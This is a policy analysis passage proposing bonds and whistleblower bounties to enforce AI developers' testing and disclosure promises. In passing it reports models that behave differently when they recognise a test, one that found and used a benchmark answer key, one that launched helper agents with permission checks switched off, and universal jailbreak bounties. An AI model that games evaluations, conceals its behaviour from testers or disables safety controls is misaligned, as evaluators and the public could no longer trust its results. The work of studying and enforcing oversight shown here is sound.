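Federal oil and gas bonds also fall far short of cleanup costs. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the government held an average of $2,122 in bonds per well in 2018, slightly less than the $2,207 held ten years earlier. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so the average bond covered at most about a tenth of the cost. Federal officials identified 89 newly orphaned wells between July 2017 and April 2019. They told GAO that cleaning up orphaned wells, and inactive wells at risk of being orphaned, could cost about $46 million.

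State bonds did little better. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compares bonds with plugging costs in 13 states and finds that in 11 of them the required bonds were too small to cover plugging an average orphaned well. Ho recommends varying the bond with factors that affect plugging costs, such as the well's depth and its distance from groundwater.

Inflation explains part of the federal shortfall. The government set its minimum bonds in the 1950s and 1960s, including $10,000 for a single lease, and kept them in force through 2023 without adjusting for inflation, according to *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026), a fact sheet from the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense. The history appears in the fact sheet's 2025 edition.

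Companies can also sell a well before the clean-up falls due. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes wells passing from the major oil companies to a string of ever smaller ones as production declines, until the last owner goes bankrupt. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells in the United States were especially likely to go to low-revenue companies. The wells that changed hands produced about as much as others in later years but were less likely to be plugged. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition*, a law review article, describes an "arms race" between fossil fuel companies trying to dodge or delay clean-up duties and regulators trying to stop them.

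### Coal companies guarantee themselves

Since 1977, US federal law has required coal companies to post a bond for restoring the land before they start surface mining. Regulators let some companies meet this requirement with only a "self-bond", which Kysar defines as a legally binding promise to pay from a company that has passed a test of its financial health. Self-bonds saved large coal companies the cost of a surety.

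The test measured a company's financial health on the day it applied, but the state would need the money only if the company later failed. When the coal market collapsed, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest American producers, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016 with self-bonds outstanding. They reorganised and most of their mines kept running, so the states did not have to collect. If the mines had closed, the states would have competed with the companies' other creditors for money to restore the land.

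A frontier developer with $20 billion in revenue would easily pass a test of financial health. But if it went bankrupt and its creditors recovered 20 cents on the dollar, an $870 million self-bond would pay $174 million, less than the $200 million the developer in the running example gained by cutting its evaluation short. Exposure of the breach could cause the bankruptcy by driving away customers and investors.

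A mine clean-up can long outlast the company responsible for it. Canada's federal government took on the Giant gold mine in the Northwest Territories and the Faro lead and zinc mine in Yukon after their owners failed in the late 1990s. Giant's large underground store of poisonous arsenic dust will need managing indefinitely. An AI developer's promise to give evaluators 20 days before release is much easier to secure with a bond, because the developer will have kept or broken it by the day of release.

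### Applying the lessons to AI

An AI developer's bond could become too small much faster than an oil well's. If the developer's revenue and its gain from an early release both doubled in a year, the $870 million bond would have to rise to $1.74 billion. A fixed amount would soon become a fee for breaking the promise, as it did for Indonesia's loggers. The terms could avoid this by tying the bond to revenue or by requiring it to be recalculated before each release. They would also have to stop a developer from moving a model, and the promises that go with it, to a weaker company before a breach was discovered.

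The success in Texas may not carry over to companies as rich as the leading AI developers. The bond there worked on small drillers that could escape their debts through bankruptcy. The largest drillers were no more likely to leave, and their record on water-protection rules barely changed. A leading AI developer is similarly wealthy, but its legal position is different. A large oil company already expected to pay for plugging its wells, so the bond added little to what it stood to lose. A developer that shortens an evaluation in California currently risks a fine of about $1 million, so an $870 million bond would considerably increase what it stands to lose. The Texas study offers no direct evidence of how such a company would respond.

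Returning the money at the right time is also difficult. An honest developer loses $43.5 million for every extra year it waits to get back an $870 million cash deposit, so a rival could harm it by dragging out a weak complaint. Costanza and Cornwell suggested a quasi-judicial body to settle disputes over refunds. But if the holder returns the money too soon, there will be no deposit left to forfeit when an employee comes forward later.

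Holding a bond for longer can lower the developer's total cost if more evidence emerges in that time. Suppose that holding the bond for two years instead of one raised the chance of proving a breach from 25% to 50%, while the chance of a wrongful forfeiture stayed at 2%. The bond needed to deter the breach would fall from $870 million to about $417 million. Holding the smaller bond for two years would cost the developer $41.7 million, slightly less than holding the larger one for one year.

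A mine differs from a safety claim mainly in what an inspector can find. An engineer can visit a mine years later, test the water and estimate the cost of repairs. If a developer cuts short an evaluation it promised to run and the model turns out to be harmless, there is no damage to repair or to reveal the broken promise. The developer also can't prove that its model will never cause a disaster, so a refund that depended on such proof might never come.

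Costanza and Perrings's reversal of the burden of proof could still work if it applied to records instead of damage. To recover the bond, the developer would have to produce access logs and a signed statement from the evaluators confirming that they had 20 working days. Without those records, it would lose the bond even if no employee had come forward. If this raised the chance of proving a breach from 25% to 60%, a bond of $400 million would be enough, even if one honest developer in ten forfeited because of lost paperwork or other mistakes. Some of the records would have to come from the evaluators, because the developer could alter its own logs.

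## What would count as a breach, and how could a developer avoid one on paper?

A developer should lose bond money only if it fails to do something it promised by a set date, or misreports a fact that records can check. The bond can therefore cover a promise of 20 working days' access or a reported test score, but not a judgment that safeguards are adequate or a forecast that no disaster will happen. Careful drafting can close most loopholes, including vague wording, last-minute amendments and the use of a sister company. But it takes a law, or a customer with enough leverage, to make a developer promise anything in the first place.

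### Which sentences could a bond cover?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a promise that a bond could cover almost as written: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Anyone can check the publication dates. Anthropic also promises to share each final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, which could be checked against the company's records.

Some of Anthropic's other procedural promises depend on its own judgment. It will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed. A company that never made that determination would never miss the deadline. The policy guarantees an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governing bodies, asks for one, or if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model.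 Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether a report meets that second condition. A bond would need a starting point that can be dated from logs, such as the first day on which 100 employees had access to the model.

Reported facts about tests can also support a bond if the developer keeps the underlying data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model received "roughly half as many flags" for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. An adjudicator would need the flags, the rules for raising them and an agreed meaning of "roughly" to check that claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety controls, or started helper agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An adjudicator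 could disprove that figure only by using Anthropic's monitoring logs, so a bond on it would be of little use without a right to inspect them.

Judgments are much harder to use. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy certain very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for models rated "High" "super vague" and objects that nobody can tell what level of assurance would be enough. Two honest experts could read the same evidence and disagree, so whether the developer kept its money would depend on which of them sat on the panel.

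A bond can still cover the material behind a judgment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It sets out the safety objective, the argument that the system meets it, the supporting evidence and the conditions under which the argument holds. The developer could stake money on the evidence being accurate, on delivering it to an independent reviewer before release, and on keeping the model's use within the stated conditions. The reviewer would judge the argument, but no money would depend on the verdict.

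Anthropic's card includes a test of running online influence campaigns, in which a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. Readers can dispute that decision because Anthropic published the score. A bond should penalise a developer for hiding such a score, and leave its classification to public argument.

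Forecasts of harm are the worst claims to attach a bond to. In the same card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and no observable event would show that rating to be false. Putting a number on the risk barely helps. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative objective of less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the true risk were 1,000 times higher, there would still be a 99% chance of no such event after ten models had each run for ten years.

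### A clause for the 20-day promise

A clause that caught both wrongs in the running example, the 15 missing days and the statement that the evaluation was "completed as planned", might read:

1. Before anyone outside the developer's corporate group can use a covered model, the developer will give an independent evaluator from the attached list at least 20 working days of access to it.
2. A day counts if the evaluator could run tests for at least six hours on the version due for release, or on one that the evaluator accepts in writing as equivalent.
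3. The developer will state in the system card how many days counted, and list any tests that the evaluator asked to run and could not.
4. On the day of release, the developer will give the holder of the bond the access logs, the evaluator's contract and a statement signed by the evaluator. It has ten working days to fill any gaps. After that, a day without supporting records is a missing day.
5. A total shortfall of less than one day costs nothing. An error in the system card matters only if it would change a reader's view of how long the evaluator had or what it could test.
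6. The developer forfeits nothing for days lost because the evaluator chose to withdraw, or because a listed government agency asked in writing for urgent release to named users. It will announce either exception on the day of release. After an urgent release, it will give the evaluator the missing days.
7. If the developer corrects the system card within five working days of learning of an error, within 30 days of release and before anyone files a claim, the adjudicator will treat the corrected text as the original.
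8. The developer forfeits a set amount for each missing day, up to $870 million.

The phrase "anyone outside the developer's corporate group" matters because companies release models in stages. Anthropic, for instance, limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. A developer that had promised testing before "public release" could first give an untested model to hundreds of businesses and call it a preview.

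The amount per missing day depends on how the developer behaved. The table applies three illustrative rates to the 15 missing days, which earned the developer $200 million. It assumes the duty to hand over records raises the chance of proving a hidden shortfall to 60%, as in the earlier discussion of refunds.

| Conduct | Forfeit per missing day | Forfeit for 15 days | Chance of paying | Average result after the $200 million gain |
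|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late performance: the card admits the shortfall, and the evaluator gets the missing days after release | $17 million | $255 million | 100% | –$55 million |
| Negligence: nobody checked, and the card gives the wrong number | $29 million | $435 million | 60% | –$61 million |
| Deliberate falsehood: someone responsible for the card knew that the number was wrong | $58 million | $870 million | 60% | –$322 million |

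The rate for late performance has to be low enough that a developer would rather admit a shortfall than hide it. If a developer lost $870 million whether it admitted the shortfall or lied, it would do better to lie and hope not to be caught. But the rate also has to exceed the gain from falling short, or the developer could profit by paying the rate instead of keeping its promise. A developer that admitted the shortfall and then never supplied the missing days would pay the $29 million rate.

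The negligence rate has to deter on its own, because a developer caught lying will say it made a mistake, and sometimes nobody will be able to prove otherwise. The rate is high enough if the chance of proof is 60%. At 25%, the average forfeit for negligence would be $109 million, and a developer that cut the evaluation short and pleaded carelessness would gain $91 million. The scale therefore works only if the developer has to hand over the records.

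### Honest errors and better prompts

Developers make innocent mistakes in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, and two days later the company corrected a wrong model name in some figures and a wrong setting in a benchmark result. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related evaluations, 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the original runs.

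A deadline of one week from publication would excuse Anthropic's kind of error and penalize OpenAI's, although nothing suggests that either company meant to mislead. It would also give a developer that found a mistake on the eighth day a reason to keep quiet. The model clause therefore gives the developer five working days from when it learns of the error. A developer that lied knew the truth from the start, so its five days begin at publication. Even if it confessed in that time, it would forfeit $255 million, more than its $200 million gain. A developer that gave all 20 days but mistakenly typed "21" would lose nothing, because the clause charges only for missing days.

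The bond holder should keep a copy of every version of a model's card. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card records that the company removed a comparison chart "to reduce confusion". That may well be the whole reason, but an adjudicator would need the original chart to check.

Results that others cannot reproduce need a different test. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 12 of 100 problems in planning laboratory work. A critic repeats the evaluation with the same model version, prompts and tools, and the model solves 18. Chance could easily explain the difference. If the model had solved 30, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the adjudicator should ask for the records of the original run.

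Now suppose the critic writes better prompts and the model solves 60 problems. The developer has not misreported anything. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. The bonded claim should therefore be that the model solved 12 problems under stated conditions, never that it "cannot" plan laboratory work. The developer would be in breach if its own staff had already gotten the model to solve 60 and it published only the score of 12.

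That leaves the public with an outdated report. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, and the developer must write a new case once progress uses up that margin. A bond could cover a similar promise, such as retesting within 30 days if an outsider shows a result above the margin.

### When the model recognises the test

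A developer can report a test accurately and still give the wrong impression if its model behaves better when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer says the rate in ordinary use is below 10%. If other evidence puts the difference at minus 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25% and the claim is false.

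Running more of the same tests would not expose a model that behaves differently in two settings. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot reveal the difference, because a model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other can have the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both. The tester has to compare the two settings directly.

Models often recognise tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that examined a model's internals and found signs of recognition on about 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Recognition can also invalidate a score, as when Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it was probably taking BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, then found the answer key and used it.

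Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. Yet the researchers saw no systematic influence of such suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but it poured the liquid after deciding that the testers probably wanted it to. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on their answers.

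A bond's terms therefore cannot apply a standard correction to every test score, but they can limit what the developer claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims by how well they hold up if the model behaves differently outside the test. "The model did this in our test" stays true, "the model does this 5% of the time" becomes weaker, and "the rate in use is below 10%" may turn out to be wrong. Their proposed audit produces a claim that states its conditions, rather than only a score. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that a safety claim can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the developer measured.

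Under a bond, the developer could promise to report how often the model showed signs of recognising each test, how the developer looked for those signs, and what happened when the developer made the test look more like ordinary use. Some tests have no realistic equivalent, and for those the developer would have to write that the difference in behaviour is unknown. The developer would breach the bond if it left out evidence of recognition it had already found, but not if the model later behaved worse in use than in a fully described test.

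### Emergencies and half-truths

An early release could sometimes be safer. If attackers were exploiting a flaw in hospital software that a new model could find and repair, waiting 20 days might do more harm than releasing the model untested. The clause's exception covers this case, but only if a listed government agency asks in writing, and only for the users the agency names. The hospitals' security teams could then have the model on the first day, while the general public waited.

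A competitor's release should not excuse a breach. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it judged to be a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. A developer can almost always cite a rival's release, so a bond with the same exception would rarely pay out. The developer could still release early and pay the rate for late performance.

Misleading omissions are harder to define. Suppose the system card truthfully states that "external evaluators had access over a four-week period" but omits that the developer had switched off their accounts for three of those weeks. A rule against "misleading" statements would catch this, but it would also encourage critics to file claims over every caveat they wanted included. OpenAI expanded the Astra card six days after release to explain that an absence of observed failures did not show that the model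 was reliable across settings. A critic could have called the shorter original misleading, and a reasonable adjudicator might have ruled either way.

A fixed form would settle most such cases. The developer would fill in the number of days that counted, the tests it refused, the model versions tested and the results it withheld. A blank or false entry would be a breach. The developer in the example would have to write "five" for the number of days. The general rule against misleading statements could remain as a backstop, limited to the subjects on the form.

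Some answers would have to stay confidential. Anthropic discloses when it redacts something, but its list of reasons for redacting is open-ended and includes protecting confidential business information. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law includes similar grounds, which Khan (2026) calls "broad enough to absorb almost anything" in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. She recommends a set list of contents, a confidential unredacted copy for a regulator, and an adjudicator for disputed redactions. The holder of a bond could keep the unredacted copy if no regulator does.

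### Promising less and publishing less

The easiest way to avoid a breach is to make no promise. A developer facing an $870 million forfeit could cut its commitment from 20 days to five, or drop it, before agreeing to any bond. That would at least be honest, and customers who cared could see the change. But bonds might leave the public with weaker promises, even if companies kept them more faithfully.

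Developers may be least likely to drop procedural promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy included both a commitment to pause and procedural commitments, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has since given up the unilateral pause but kept the officer role. Procedural promises are easier to keep and don't depend on what rivals do.

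A private contract cannot force an unwilling company to promise more. A government or a large customer could require a minimum set of bonded claims before doing business with a developer, but covering every frontier developer would take a law. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) compares this to bank regulation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed their own stress-test scenarios. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve set common scenarios, though banks could still use their own models to calculate the results. A law on AI testing could similarly set how long outsiders get access and what the report must contain, while letting developers and evaluators choose the tests.

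The legal minimum should probably stay narrow. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy welcomes the end of some old requirements that they think distorted the company's safety work. A legal minimum that prescribed particular safeguards could also distort safety work, and would be harder to undo. A duty to give evaluators 20 days and report what happened is less likely to cause that problem.

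A developer can also avoid a breach by publishing less, since it cannot misstate a result in a model card that it never issues. Ayobami notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite having committed to report its models' capabilities and limitations. A bond can address this if its terms return the money only if the developer completes the form. Without a bond, a developer would have to publish only what the law requires.

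### "As appropriate", amendments and sister companies

A developer can also avoid a breach by weakening the verb in a commitment. OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which it could satisfy without consulting anyone. Stelling and colleagues similarly found that developers tend to commit in their frameworks to "developing" protections without specifying them in advance.

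The parties to a bond can fix this without a law by attaching a separate list of bonded claims. Every claim on the list would name an actor, an action and a date, and none could use phrases such as "may" or "as appropriate". The terms could forbid the developer from describing anything else as bonded. They could also require the adjudicator to read unclear wording against the developer, which would give its lawyers a reason to write clearly. Ayobami's proposal goes further and would need a law, because it would have regulators replace promises that a company "may pause development if necessary" with set actions for each level of risk.

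Amendments are a more serious threat because developers change their frameworks often, usually without identifying each change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Its rules require it to publish each new version no later than the day that version takes effect. Under such a rule, the developer in the example could replace "20" with "five" on the morning of release without breaking a promise. OpenAI gives itself up to 30 days after a material update to its Frontier Governance Framework to publish the changes and its reasons for them.

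A bond should therefore cover a stored copy of the text, even if the developer later changes its website. If the developer has several policy documents, the bond should also specify which ones it covers. Otherwise, the developer could remove a promise from the bond's coverage by moving it to another document. OpenAI (2026), for example, describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and uses a newer document for its legal obligations.

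Weaker terms could take effect after 90 days' notice, and only for models that evaluators had not yet begun to test. The early release gains the developer about three weeks, so a 90-day wait would remove the reason to weaken the terms. Stronger terms could apply at once. Some of Anthropic's revisions add oversight. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. A freeze on all changes would have delayed this oversight as well.

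The notice should list each change and whether it strengthens or weakens a promise. Zhu found that a marked-up copy of one small revision to Anthropic's policy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries did not identify two of them. But a marked-up copy does not show which edits matter or whether they weaken a promise. The parties could sort the edits using the six tests that Zhu used for a material change, including whether an edit alters who must act, what the developer must disclose or what follows from a result.

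Although all of this can go into the contract, the contract cannot make the developer renew the bond when it expires. A notice period would warn customers before the bond lapsed, but only a law or a buyer's continuing demand could keep it in place.

A developer could also avoid a breach by moving the work to an affiliate. Large developers already divide legal responsibility between companies, often for ordinary regulatory reasons. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the European Union. Anthropic also has an Irish company that provides its models in Europe. If only the American company had promised the 20 days, an affiliate could release the model after five days without breaching that promise.

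The model clause prevents this by making release by any company in the group count as release by the developer. The sister company does not have to sign anything, because the developer forfeits its own money. The clause could also cover copies and modified versions of the model, so that renaming the model would not free the developer from its promise. The terms could make the developer forfeit its bond if it sold the model to an unrelated company that had not first posted an equal bond. They could not bind a buyer that had not agreed to them, or a new company founded by executives who had left the developer. Binding those companies would take a law that attached the duty to the model itself.

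## Who would find a breach, and what should they be paid?

The developer's employees or the staff of its outside evaluators would be the most likely to expose a hidden breach. In the running example, a reward of about $20 million would be reasonable for an employee who might lose a well-paid career by speaking up. That is 2.3% of the $870 million bond, far below the 10 to 30% that American securities regulators pay, but the bond is much larger than most of their penalties. The main American laws and bills on AI whistleblowers offer protection from retaliation but no reward, so the bond's terms would have to provide for the bounty.

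### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can catch a developer that contradicts its own published documents. The accusations against xAI, OpenAI and Google described earlier rested largely on public material, such as release dates, test scores and safety reports.

Outsiders can also attack the model itself, and developers already pay them to do so. In 2025, OpenAI raised its top payment for a security flaw to $100,000. It also offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would bypass a model's safeguards on all ten questions in a biology set. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its own safeguards the same year.

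But cutting an evaluation short leaves no trace in the model's behaviour. The evidence is in account permissions, a contract, a release calendar and some emails, all on private systems. Someone who reads in the system card that the evaluation was "completed as planned" has no reason to ask for these records.

Under the model clause in the previous section, if the evaluator truthfully signed for five days, the bond holder would find the shortfall without a whistleblower. The bounty matters most when the paperwork is false, for example because someone edited the access logs or because the evaluator signed for 20 days out of fear of losing access to the next model.

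An evaluation organisation should get its ordinary fee for signing an honest statement, and no bounty. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) similarly suggests that auditors may not need the same rewards as other people, since they already have reasons to report wrongdoing. But a tester at the organisation who reveals that it signed a false statement should be eligible for a bounty, because they are risking their job.

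### How the United States pays informants

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays people who voluntarily bring it original information about violations. If the information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the informants share 10 to 30% of the money collected. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists the factors that raise the percentage (important information, extensive help and use of the company's internal reporting system) and those that lower it (unreasonable delay and involvement in the wrongdoing). When the maximum award would be $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30% unless something counts against the claimant.

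The SEC made 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The total varies widely from year to year. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* gives $600 million for 2023, $255 million for 2024 and $60 million for 2025.

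A single award can make up much of a year's total whistleblower payments. In April 2026, the SEC awarded more than $50 million to a whistleblower who helped early in its investigation of a company that misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). A false system card would be a similar wrong, though its readers may not be investors.

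Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company has cheated the federal government can sue on the government's behalf. The Justice Department can take over the case or leave it to the whistleblower. A company that loses owes three times the damage plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30% of the recovery. Some judges doubt that the Constitution allows such suits, an objection discussed in a later section.

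The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits that year. Of the $6.8 billion, more than $5.3 billion came from whistleblower suits, including those filed in earlier years. The government has not received all of this money. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes a $1.6 billion verdict against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that was still under appeal.

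Both schemes could cover some false safety claims. An employee could report a developer to the SEC if its system card misled its investors. A False Claims Act suit might succeed if the developer had billed a federal agency under a contract that required the 20 days of testing, since the Justice Department already pursues contractors that knowingly break cybersecurity requirements. But probably neither scheme would cover a developer that misled only the general public.

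A bond would have an advantage over the SEC's programme because the money to pay informants would be set aside before they came forward. The SEC pays informants a share of what it collects, and in one 2025 case it granted an award but paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money.

### Do rewards bring more and better tips?

Most of the whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied seem to have acted at least partly from conscience. The researchers drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries, and recorded 58 details about each from interviews and press reports. At least 26 of the 30 (87%) had moral motives, and at least ten also held a grudge. Money was part of the motive in eight cases (27%).

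Between 57% and 67% of those who came forward suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% damaged their careers. The figures are ranges because some cases were unclear from the sources.

Money may matter more than these cases suggest. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. The lists also include only famous cases in which the whistleblower exposed the wrongdoing. They leave out people who saw wrongdoing but kept quiet because they couldn't afford to speak up, who are the people a reward might persuade.

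The choice of sample also helps explain why at least 90% of these whistleblowers were insiders, since a list of whistleblowers leaves out many frauds that journalists, auditors or regulators uncovered. In 2010, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales started with the frauds instead, examining 216 alleged cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees had exposed only 17% of them. In health care, where the False Claims Act often offers employees a reward, they had exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Other differences between health care and those industries may explain part of this large gap.

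Later research on the False Claims Act also supports rewards. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in 2021 that stronger financial incentives led whistleblowers to file more suits. The government joined a larger share of those suits and more of them ended in settlements, so the extra suits do not seem to have been mostly worthless. Jetson Leder-Luis estimated that Medicare whistleblower suits that recovered $1.9 billion also saved the programme about $19 billion by deterring further overbilling. These studies of financial fraud offer only an analogy, because fraud usually leaves accounts for an investigator to check, while a shortened AI evaluation may leave only a few emails and logs.

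A reward could also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's review of experiments, which found that rewards made people more likely to report but found conflicting evidence on whether they also weakened moral motives. In another study they cite, 26 drug-industry whistleblowers who had sued under the False Claims Act still gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Half reported stress-related health problems, which a payment at the end of the case would do little to prevent.

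### What AI insiders have now

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and they argue that the law had offered him little protection.

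California employees now have stronger protection in some cases. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the state's Labor Code protects people who report a violation of any law to the government or inside the company. An employee who told the state about the five-day evaluation would probably be protected, because the evaluation breached SB 53.

SB 53 also has whistleblower protections, but they are narrow. They cover employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible. If an employee warns of a danger instead of reporting a violation, the danger has to meet a threshold that Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 offers no reward for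 either kind of report.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide. A company that retaliated would have to reinstate them, pay double their lost wages and compensate them for other losses. The bill includes no reward for whistleblowers. In June 2026, two of its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues describe protections in both the amendment and the draft but mention no rewards.

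Even the protections might not cover the running example. The Senate bill applies to violations of federal law and to failures to respond appropriately to a substantial danger. If the model was harmless and the developer broke only California law, an employee who reported the missing 15 days might have no claim.

Outside evaluators would have even less protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill doesn't cover them, although they may be the first to notice that a developer has reported their results selectively. The bill also leaves open whether a fired employee can recover unvested equity, which can be a large part of a senior researcher's pay.

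The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would give people who report illegal exports of AI chips 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. Those fines can be large enough to make reporting worthwhile. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act creates no civil penalty that an informant could share. Even if California paid an informant 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty, the payment would be $300,000, a small fraction of the equity that Kokotajlo risked.

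A private bond would fund payments to employees who report a breach, but leave gaps in their legal protection. Federal law lets an employee disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. A private adjudicator is not a government official, and breaking a promise is not always illegal. Laws against retaliation also tend to protect reports to officials or managers, not to the holder of a bond.

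The developer would therefore have to agree, as part of the bond, not to fire, sue or withhold equity from anyone who gives evidence to the adjudicator in confidence. It would also have to waive any nondisclosure agreement that forbids such disclosures. The waiver should cover only the evidence a claim requires. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one of the rival's employees.

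### Working out the reward

A reward has to make coming forward worthwhile for someone with a lot to lose. Suppose an employee who exposes the shortened evaluation loses $2 million in equity and earns $1 million a year less for five years, a total of $7 million. If the adjudicator would accept the employee's evidence 63% of the time, as in the earlier deterrence example, the reward would have to be about $11 million ($7 million divided by 0.63) for the employee to break even on average. Most people would want more than that before risking their career on somebody else's decision, so $20 million is a reasonable figure. Some would come forward for less because they thought it was right.

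A few researchers have much more to lose. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered his staff $100 million signing bonuses. A $20 million reward would not compensate for losing such an offer, but employees with more ordinary salaries also see release calendars and access logs.

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a larger share than the SEC's 10 to 30%, unless the penalties are big enough to make up the difference. They draw on the economist Yehonatan Givati, who found that the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's gain and with what the whistleblower personally stands to lose. In this example the penalty is easily big enough. A single forfeited bond would equal about four-fifths of the $1.095 billion that the SEC (2026) obtained in orders across all its cases in fiscal year 2026.

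The terms could pay an insider 30% of the forfeit, up to $20 million. The table compares this rule with the SEC's percentages, using the model clause's daily rates for negligence and deliberate falsehood.

| Proven breach | Forfeit | 10% share | 30% share | 30% share, capped at $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day, negligence | $29 million | $2.9 million | $8.7 million | $8.7 million |
| One day, deliberate | $58 million | $5.8 million | $17.4 million | $17.4 million |
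| 15 days, negligence | $435 million | $43.5 million | $130.5 million | $20 million |
| 15 days, deliberate | $870 million | $87 million | $261 million | $20 million |

Nobody would receive a bounty if the developer had already admitted the shortfall in its system card. The reward for one negligently missed day is below the employee's break-even point of $11 million, so some small breaches would go unreported. Raising the reward would give the claimant a larger share of a small forfeit, which would make collusion easier.

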